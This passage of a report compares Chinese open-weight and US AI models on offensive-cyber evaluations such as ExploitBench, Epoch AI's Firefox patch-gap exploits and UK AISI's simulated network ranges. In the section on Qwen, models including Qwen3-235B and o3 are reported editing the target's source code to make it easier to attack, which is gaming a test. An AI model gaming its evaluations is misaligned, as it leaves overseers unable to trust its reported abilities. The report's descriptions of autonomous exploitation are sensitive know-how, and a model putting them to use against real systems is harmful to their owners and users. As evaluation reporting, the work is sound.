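| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 flaws but didn't gain control of memory through any of them. The three public US models in the table went one stage further on 12 to 16 flaws and then also got stuck, mostly at the sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also public, got that far on 10, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stalled where K2.6 did. So in May K2.6 was about one stage behind the stronger public US models. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, was far ahead of the other models. In one case it completed an attack by a route that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed privately and rejected as too complex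 to work reliably.

The turn limit doesn't explain the difference. Failed runs stopped with very different numbers of turns left, whereas most would have reached the 300-turn limit if they had been short of turns. Computation per turn did vary a lot. An average K2.6 run cost $5.41 and an average Mythos Preview run cost $203.93, so the models did very different amounts of reasoning within the same limit.

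Lee and Brumley also ran the models with automatic reminders, such as one to submit whatever they had after 50 turns without a submission. With these, K2.6 triggered 21 flaws and gained some control inside the engine on 3. GPT-5.5 improved more, from 13 flaws to 22 at that stage, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. With OpenAI's own command-line tool, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw. The scaffold can therefore change a model's result by several flaws in either direction, but these changes were much smaller than the gap between Mythos Preview and the other models.

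### Kimi K3 against the US models

UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the model's weights. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% and K3 scored 32.2%, and notes that the US models in the average are unnamed.

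CAISI had published its own ExploitBench scores two weeks earlier, in its report on GLM-5.2. Side by side, the two sets look like this:

| Model | CAISI, 8 July (%) | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, average | – | 76.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 24 |

K3's score of 32.2% is about 5 of the 16 milestones per flaw, almost exactly what the hypothetical model above would score by triggering every flaw but gaining no control. K3's actual results were probably more mixed, with some control over memory on certain flaws and no crash at all on others. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable US models did so on 20 on average.

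K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws, but its true success rate on flaws like these could still be above zero. If that rate were 7%, K3 would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. A much higher rate, such as the US models' 49%, is unlikely.

The US models also did well on the flaws they failed to exploit fully. If each complete exploit collected all 16 milestones, 20 of them would account for 320 of the roughly 500 milestones in a 76.2% score. The other 21 flaws would account for about 180, or 8 to 9 each, which is more than K3 averaged across all the flaws.

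K3 improved on GLM-5.2 by more than the raw scores of 32.2% and 24% suggest. Without the 12.5 points a model gets for reaching the code, K3 scores 19.7% and GLM-5.2 scores 11.5%, a gain of around 70% in the part of the score that requires any exploitation. Z.ai and Moonshot released the two models a month apart.

The average of 76.2% is 19 points above Mythos Preview's score from two weeks earlier. The institutes most likely used newer US models, since they describe their comparison group as the most recent frontier models. K3 is 6 to 9 points behind the public models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 44 points behind the institutes' average.

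### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores

Neither document explains why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on 8 July and 24% on 23 July. CAISI gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the first score. If the second has a similar error, the 2.6-point gap is about two standard errors of the difference, so chance could just barely explain it.

The other obvious possible explanation is a change in the set-up. For its July report, CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect, its usual testing software, and switched on AutoNudge, which appears to correspond to the automatic reminders in the original paper. The account of the joint test doesn't describe the scaffold or the token budget for ExploitBench. In May, reminders alone changed some models' results by several flaws, so a small change in the set-up could easily account for 2.6 points.

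Scores in different columns of the table aren't directly comparable. K3's lead of about 8 points over GLM-5.2 comes from the later test, and GLM-5.2's deficit of 16.7 points to Opus 4.8 comes from the earlier one. Comparing K3 with Opus 4.8 means comparing across the two tests. If the later test gave every model a score 2.6 points higher, K3 would have scored just under 30% on the earlier one, still between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8.

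CAISI lists DeepSeek V4 Pro's ExploitBench result as not available, and Lee and Brumley did not test any DeepSeek or Qwen models.

Percentages from other sources also need care, because they are calculated differently. Lee and Brumley count a stage as reached if any of three runs reached it, while Epoch AI's chart uses the average fraction of milestones reached across runs. For the same runs, the first method always gives a result at least as high as the second, and the gap is widest for a model that succeeds only occasionally.

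ExploitBench also leaves out the last part of an attack on a browser user. Code execution on a test build is a large part of such an attack, but Lee and Brumley don't grade whether the exploit carries a useful payload, avoids security software or works when the attacker is unsure which version the victim is running.

### Tests of vulnerability finding

CyberGym, the best-known large benchmark in this area, has 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best result in the benchmark's original tests was 20%, according to Lee and Brumley.

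CyberGym, often described as a test of finding vulnerabilities, only partly measures that skill, because the model is told that a flaw exists and roughly what kind it is. The model still has to find the right place and work out how to reach it, which is useful but easier than starting from nothing. Real discovery is much harder. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the CyberGym paper reports 759 raw crashes that yielded 9 confirmed zero-days after manual checking, or about one for every 84 crashes.

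The highest score for a Chinese model was reported by its own developer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The difference of 0.7 points is about 11 of the test's 1,507 tasks. A different scaffold or budget could easily produce a gap that small, so it is fairer to call GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5 than ahead of it. With scores in the mid-eighties, the test also has little room left to separate the best models.

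CAISI did not use CyberGym in its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so there is no government score for DeepSeek or Kimi to compare with Z.ai's figure.

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which tests models on ordinary commercial products, shows more clearly what Kimi K3 can do on real targets. K3 had no verified solves. Irregular says that K3 made meaningful progress and showed relevant research skills, but did not reach a confirmed effect on security. GLM-5.2 had the same result a month earlier. Irregular doesn't say how far K3 got, so "meaningful progress" could mean a suspicious piece of code or a crash one step short of an exploit. Irregular attributes the remaining gap with the strongest closed models mostly to reliability over long stretches of work, and less to security knowledge. This would fit K3's strong results on short tasks, where it had little opportunity to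 go off track.

Z.ai claims a much larger result on real software. It worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies to look for flaws using GLM-5.3, and ChinaTechNews.com reports 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 major projects. More than 1,000 were of medium to high risk, and some of the vulnerabilities were in Android, Windows and macOS. For comparison, Anthropic says the defenders with access to Mythos Preview through its Glasswing programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

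Both numbers reflect the work of skilled people as well as the models, because people chose the targets, ran the tools and checked the results. Neither company has given the figures needed for a comparison, such as the number of false alarms or the hours of expert time per flaw. Z.ai's count makes it unlikely that GLM-5.3's score came only from memorised answers, because a model can't memorise a flaw that nobody has reported. Memorisation is a reasonable concern in tests with planted flaws, where GLM-5.3 often relied on its memory of the original code.

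The Chinese government appears to regard these abilities as sensitive. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI-driven tools for generating malware and restricting exports of AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The draft was still open for public comment at the time.

### GLM-5.3 and the jump in exploit writing

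Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The title of Z.ai's announcement, "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", instead suggests that the hacking skills were a by-product of training the model to code. Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks.

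Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, or nearly 9 milestones per flaw. That is more than double the score of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and among the models Z.ai tested, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. This is a developer's figure, but it is consistent with the independent ones. It implies that GLM-5.2 scored below 27.2% in Z.ai's testing, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and 24% in the two government tests. GLM-5.3's score is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though the two testers may have used different set-ups.

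Several outsiders have since looked at the model:

- CAISI published an assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.
- Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, did their own tests and concluded that GLM-5.3 has strong capabilities for building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview does.
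- Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October. It found that the model's ability to write exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for holding back models with strong cyber skills, so its assessment might overstate the danger. However, its basic finding on whether the model can build exploits matches the other two, and a US agency, a Japanese agency and the developer have no common reason to exaggerate.

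### Epoch AI's Firefox study

The most concrete evidence comes from an experiment on a real, current browser, Firefox. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla develops Firefox in public and adds security fixes to the source code, described as ordinary improvements, before it ships the version that contains them. For a short time, called the patch gap, anyone can read the fix while all users still run the flawed version. Attackers have always been able to exploit this gap in principle, but they needed expert knowledge to notice which of many small changes mattered and to build an attack before the update arrived.

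Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how Epoch AI gave this task to GLM-5.3. The model received the current Firefox release, some simple tools and all the information public as of the release date. After an initial instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, it had to pick out the security fixes, choose which flaws to use and build the attack without help. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the visitor opened the page, with no click or download.

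GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox releases that Mozilla shipped between 17 September and 26 October 2026, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation. Epoch allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours. An attacker could use the access it gained to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

This result is more impressive than the ExploitBench results because nobody told the model which flaw to use, the fixes were too new to have been in its training data, and success meant achieving the outcome a criminal would want. The model also showed some ability to find flaws. Its attacks on the most recent releases combined a flaw from the patch gap with an unpublished one. Since the model had only public information and chose its own route, it presumably discovered the unpublished flaw itself.

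The main reason for caution about the count of six is that several of the attacks relied on that second flaw, so they are not independent successes. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make future attacks of this kind harder. It isn't known whether GLM-5.3 could find a replacement for another $1,000.

The six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of the more than $100,000 Epoch spent on the Firefox work. The rest went on building a realistic offline test environment and on preliminary experiments. An attacker could skip some of this, since part of the expense was for keeping the test contained and fair. But someone starting from scratch should expect to pay more than $1,000 for the first working attack and closer to $1,000 for later ones.

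Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome, and GLM-5.3 failed. Its ExploitBench score covers only known flaws in V8, Chrome's engine, with the fix supplied. A model can do well on that test and still be unable to get through the whole browser, which has further layers of protection around V8. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into the failure, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

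Closed models had already done similar work. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working code-execution exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch's Firefox result of six out of six does not mean that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview, because the tests differed. Anthropic counted exploits per patch and required code execution. Epoch required a stolen file and let the model choose among the available patches, so it needed only one good flaw per release.

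For Firefox users, the timing matters more than the ranking. Firefox and Chrome now both update weekly. If an attacker needs up to two days after a release to build an attack, it works for about five days before the next release on everyone, including people who install every update immediately.

### Whether DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi has caught up with GLM-5.3

No DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi model has done so in any published test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, which combines several benchmarks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in the institutes' test, more than 20 points below the figure Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no ExploitBench score from CAISI, and Epoch's account of the Firefox work describes attacks only by GLM-5.3.

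Some of this is due to a lack of testing. Nobody has published an attempt to repeat the Firefox study with Kimi K3, whose weights were public throughout, or with a DeepSeek or Qwen model. K3 might have managed an attack on at least one release, since it could adapt public exploit techniques and complete browser exploitation tasks in Irregular's tests. That is less likely because it didn't reach code execution on any of the 41 V8 flaws, but Firefox doesn't use V8, and stealing a file doesn't always require running code.

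Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the strongest of these models at finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. Ament and colleagues wrote at the end of October that early benchmark data suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 in this area. This seems inconsistent with Moonshot's announcement that it had reduced the model's hacking skills. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the company's launch post as unusually frank about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

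Both statements can be true, because a company can weaken a model's hacking ability and still end up with one that hacks better than its rivals' models. The extra training that improved K3.1 Pro's general coding also helps with exploits. Moonshot said it aimed not to extend the absolute frontier, which closed US models held in October 2026, well above any open-weight model. A version of K3.1 Pro that beat GLM-5.3 but stayed below Mythos 5 would therefore meet that aim as Moonshot phrased it, while giving the public the most capable open-weight hacking model so far.

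## Attacks on simulated networks

Chinese open-weight models trail US models by more on simulated networks than on short tasks. In July 2026 Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the best US models completed it in six or seven. On a much harder network that UK AISI reported on in December, two OpenAI models succeeded in every run that finished. UK AISI has published no result for a Chinese model on that network.

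### What a network adds to a single task

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine, but what's worth stealing is normally somewhere else. In a typical intrusion, the attacker breaks into a web server, finds a password in one of its files, uses it to log in to a second machine that the outside world can't reach, and then looks for an account with more rights. Each step depends on something from an earlier one, such as a password, a foothold or knowledge of which routes failed. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that tests of isolated tasks miss this dependency, along with the complexity and uncertainty of real campaigns.

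GPT-5.3-Codex did well on single tasks but failed at attacks on simulated networks. Irregular had found the same pattern in GPT-5.2-Codex, which completed none of the firm's multi-stage scenarios.

Part of the difficulty is memory, because a long attack produces far more text than a model can read at once. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's researchers handle this by having the model summarise the earlier turns when the conversation passes 130,000 tokens and continue from the summary. They used this set-up for non-cyber benchmarks and say the protocol for the cyber tests was nearly identical. If the summary leaves out a password or a half-finished line of attack, the model has to find it again or do without it.

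### The Last Ones

UK AISI's main cyber range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in 4 subnets (sections of a network that can't freely reach each other). Experts built a 32-step attack route that runs from scouting the network to taking it over. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to trick an employee or break in from the internet.

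TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* says the steps include compromising the system that builds and deploys the company's software and, finally, stealing data. It notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Improving from step 11 to step 17 is therefore not the same amount of progress as improving from step 17 to step 23.

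If the conversation stayed near 130,000 tokens, the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt would allow about 770 turns, and a shorter conversation would allow more. McFadyen and colleagues say that the model is told whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal about partial progress. It isn't told that it has reached step 17 or that 15 steps remain.

### How far each model got

The table combines results that UK AISI published between April and July 2026, some of them jointly with CAISI.

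| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none reported |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

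DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst. It made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025 that was not at the cyber frontier even then. On UK AISI's narrow tasks, V4 Pro matched the stronger Opus 4.5, so its relative performance fell more than its rivals' did when it had to combine skills.

UK AISI reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. It then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. UK AISI says the results on its other ranges were broadly consistent with this, but it treats range results as weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges.

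Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, completed an average of 17 steps, six more than GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack once. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6 in the spring, but the leading US models had since improved. UK AISI and CAISI report that those models, which they do not name, averaged 28.5 steps, and that four publicly released closed models had completed the range in earlier tests.

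An average of 28.5 out of 32 leaves little room for improvement, so The Last Ones can still measure progress among open-weight models but is nearly useless for distinguishing between the best closed models.

UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of that network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. Taken by itself, that difference could be due to chance, but the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

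### An average of 17 steps and one success in ten

The average shows how far Kimi K3 usually gets, while the one complete run shows that it can get through every step on this route. For example, a model that always reached step 28 and then failed at the same obstacle would have a high average but would never complete an attack.

The complete run also raises K3's average. Its ten runs averaged 17 steps, or 170 in total. The complete run covered all 32, so the other nine averaged about 15. If the leading US models completed 6.5 runs in 10, midway between the rates of the two best, their failed runs would have averaged about 22 steps by the same calculation, further than K3's.

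Small differences in reliability grow over a long chain. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model passes each step with the same probability *q* and stops at its first failure. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is *q*^32, and the average number of steps it completes is

*q*(1 − *q*^32) / (1 − *q*)

Raising *q* from 0.93 to 0.987 increases the share of attacks the model finishes from about 10% to 66%, and its average from 12 steps to 26. Only about six more percentage points of reliability per step would therefore be needed to raise K3's success rate to that of the best US models.

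K3's actual average was 17, not 12, so its failures were not spread evenly. It succeeded at more than 93% of the early steps and failed more often at later ones, as expected if the later steps are harder.

One success in ten attempts also gives a very imprecise estimate of K3's true success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25% to 44.5%. A model with a 0.25% success rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, so a much lower rate would be unlikely to produce this result. A model with a 44.5% success rate would succeed at most once in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time.

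Within this range, an attacker would need about 69 attempts to have an even chance of one complete attack if the true success rate is 1%, 7 if it is 10%, and 2 if it is 30%. The ten runs are too few to show which of these rates is closest.

They do show that K3 is less reliable than the best US models. A model with a true success rate of 60% would complete at most one of ten attacks in only about 1 in 600 tests. But K3's result is not clearly worse than the 3 in 10 of GPT-5.5 or the first Mythos Preview, because a model with a 30% success rate would do as badly as K3 about 15% of the time. K3 completed 5 fewer steps on average than the first Mythos Preview, which is better evidence of a gap.

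UK AISI points out that when a model stalls, the record of the run doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long operation. There is some evidence that K3 lost track. It completed every step once, so it did not lack any of the skills outright, although it may have needed luck on the hardest steps. Either explanation is possible for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, which have no reported complete run.

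### CyScenarioBench

CyScenarioBench, a multi-stage suite from a different tester, Irregular, measures the same ability on different networks. At the end of 2025, every model with a public result on it had scored 0%. Closed US models began to solve scenarios in early 2026.

GLM-5.2 solved none of the scenarios. It often finished scouting the target or an early stage of exploitation but got no further. A month later, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a scenario. K3 had to keep track of the attack through an application's internal logic, stolen credentials and several systems, and recover from repeated setbacks. Irregular concluded that K3 was substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions. Irregular didn't publish how many attempts K3 made or how many scenarios were in the set, so the result shows that K3 can solve a scenario but not how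 often.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for any openly available model. K3 presumably solved one or two. During the attacks, GLM-5.3 gained access to protected services, opened alternative connections to move through networks, and coordinated its work across several machines.

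Counting the scenarios that a model solved "at least once" is generous, because one success in twenty runs counts the same as success in every run.

The same report gives a result for a US frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the difference between 23% and 90% is only approximate. It is too large to come from an unlucky choice of a dozen scenarios, though GPT-6 Astra's set could have been easier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some evidence against that, because the set included a scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

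CyScenarioBench and The Last Ones gave broadly similar results. On both, GLM-5.2 stalled in the early stages, K3 reached the end at least once, and the best US models succeeded much more often. Irregular and the two government institutes built their networks separately, so the two results together are better evidence than either alone. There are no published results on either test for Qwen or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

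### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones is easier than a real company network in several ways, most of which AISI had already listed when it tested Mythos Preview in April. Nobody is defending the network, as in most capture-the-flag puzzles. It has no security software to block an attack or raise an alarm, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

In a monitored network, scanning machines, guessing passwords and leaving failed exploits behind can all expose an attacker. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack, even a model that never made a mistake would succeed only 19% of the time. For K3, a one-in-ten chance of success would fall to about one in fifty. The 5% is an invented figure, and real alarms often go unread, but the calculation shows how even modest monitoring could greatly reduce a long attack's chance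 of success.

The simulated networks also have a planted route, so a way through is certain to exist, as in a capture-the-flag puzzle. A real network may have no route from the web server to the customer database, and much of an attacker's skill lies in judging when to give up on a machine.

The model also starts inside the network, so The Last Ones doesn't test whether it can break in, for example by sending a convincing email to an employee, which is often a separate problem. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion about K3 to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", which many real organisations have, and to cases in which someone directs the model to attack and gives it access.

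The tests understate the models' practical capability in some ways. UK AISI uses a simple scaffold, and a person who stepped in whenever the model got stuck would probably get much better results. AISI also expects scores to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. A patient attacker with a good scaffold could do better than the range results suggest against an undefended network, but worse against a defended one.

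### Zero Energy, the harder range

UK AISI's newest range addresses some of these gaps. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. UK AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

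*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network that runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows machines. The corporate, management and research parts of the company each have their own Active Directory forest, a self-contained installation with its own administrators. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts. The systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, and automated security software defends the network in every run.

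The model starts on a machine with a network connection but no login for any of the Windows domains. It receives only a goal, which is to recover the password hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. A hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and an attacker can often use it to log in without learning the password.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the results:

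| Model | Runs completed | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 (an infrastructure fault stopped the 12th) | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | all | 0 |

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs may still fail sometimes, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do this only about one time in twenty. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is most likely the time of the fastest run.

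Zorz reports that the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

A router configuration error made the range easier than UK AISI intended. It let a model fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so the model could reach protected internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that check logins) directly from its starting machine. UK AISI had meant models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. Because the models skipped this opening stage, the test measured their ability to break in from outside less well than UK AISI had planned.

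The comparison between models still holds despite the error, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same faulty router and failed every time. The two Astra models also found a route that nobody had planted, which included a flaw the builders didn't know about, and real networks have misconfigured routers too.

The range was also easier to attack in other ways. It had no security team or AI responder to act on alarms. UK AISI switched off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, because they did not work well on nested virtual machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems. These absences probably made it easier to attack in some ways and harder in others, since cloud login services add protection, while old systems and careless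 users give attackers extra openings.

The US models ran with their safeguards off, as in the Kimi K3 test. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so Zero Energy is evidently not fully hardened.

No Chinese model has a published result on Zero Energy. UK AISI reported on three OpenAI models and says it expects to test other developers' frontier models in future. On current evidence, the open-weight models of 2026 would probably fail. GLM-5.3 ranked behind GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own ExploitBench results, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. Kimi K3 completed the far easier Last Ones in only one of ten attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to judge because it has no published result on either range.

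## Tests of Qwen, and what extra training added

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a cyber score for any Qwen model. Existing scores come from universities, a Chinese laboratory and security firms, and in most of them Qwen is well behind US models of the same date. Researchers have found Qwen more useful as a base for further training. Alibaba releases small versions with open weights, so a university team can retrain one and measure how much hacking skill it gains. In 2025 such training raised one Qwen model's score from 22% to 33% on 323 capture-the-flag puzzles. In September 2026 a team of seven reported a retrained Qwen model that solved 63% of CyberGym. That is nearly three times the best score in the benchmark's original tests, but more than 20 percentage points below the best models of 2026.

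### What the government institutes left out

CAISI reviewed logs from its earlier tests of Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B on Cybench, and of Qwen3-235B on CVE-Bench. It published how these models tried to cheat, but not how many tasks they solved. On CVE-Bench, Qwen3-235B edited its own copy of the target's source code to make the program easier to attack, as did o3, R1 and several other models. This never worked, because the real target ran on a different server.

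UK AISI says it chose models for its July 2026 comparison that might lead open-weight models in cyber capability when they came out, which meant DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The institute evidently didn't expect an open Qwen model to lead, but that is not evidence of how one would have scored. Testing Qwen's flagship, Qwen4-Max, is now less urgent for comparing open-weight models, because it is closed and the open Qwen models are much smaller.

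### Qwen beside US models

The most recent comparison on attack tasks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested Qwen3-Max, a closed model, on a benchmark called PACEbench. It has 32 tasks built on known flaws:

- 17 tasks with a single flaw in a web application
- 7 tasks that mix vulnerable machines with sound ones, so the model has to work out which to attack
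- 5 chains, in which the model must break into one machine to reach the next
- 3 flaws behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests

Each model had up to five attempts at each task. The overall score gives the four groups weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Model | Single flaws | Mixed machines | Chains | Behind a firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
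| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

Qwen3-Max did best among the Chinese models and slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro. Its score was three times that of Kimi K2.

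The size of the US lead depends on the firewall results, which are inconsistent in the laboratory's report. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each succeeding on one of the three firewall tasks, which adds 0.067 to each model's overall score, but Liu and colleagues write in the text that no model succeeded on any of them. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls to about 0.27 overall and GPT-5.2 to about 0.21, which is barely ahead of Qwen3-Max.

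All the models scored lower as the tasks became more realistic. Qwen3-Max fell from 0.35 on single flaws to 0.133 on chains. The chain scores reflect only partial progress, since solving one task in five would have scored 0.2.

This result is of little use to someone who wants to run Qwen at home. The laboratory's list of models also includes the open-weight Qwen3-235B, but the cyber table has no row for it.

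The most complete scores for open Qwen models date from August 2025 and are now out of date. They come from two papers by a group at Monash University and Amazon on training models to solve CTF puzzles, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Both use the same 323 puzzles, of which 91 are high-school-level puzzles from InterCode-CTF, 192 are university competition puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, and 40 are from Cybench. The table gives the percentage that each model solved, with the retrained models in the last two rows.

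| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 72.5 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 70.3 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B after Cyber-Zero training | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B after CTF-Dojo training | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |

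Without extra training, Qwen3-Coder performed about as well as Kimi K2 and worse than DeepSeek V3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed all three, and Anthropic had already released the stronger Claude 4 models.

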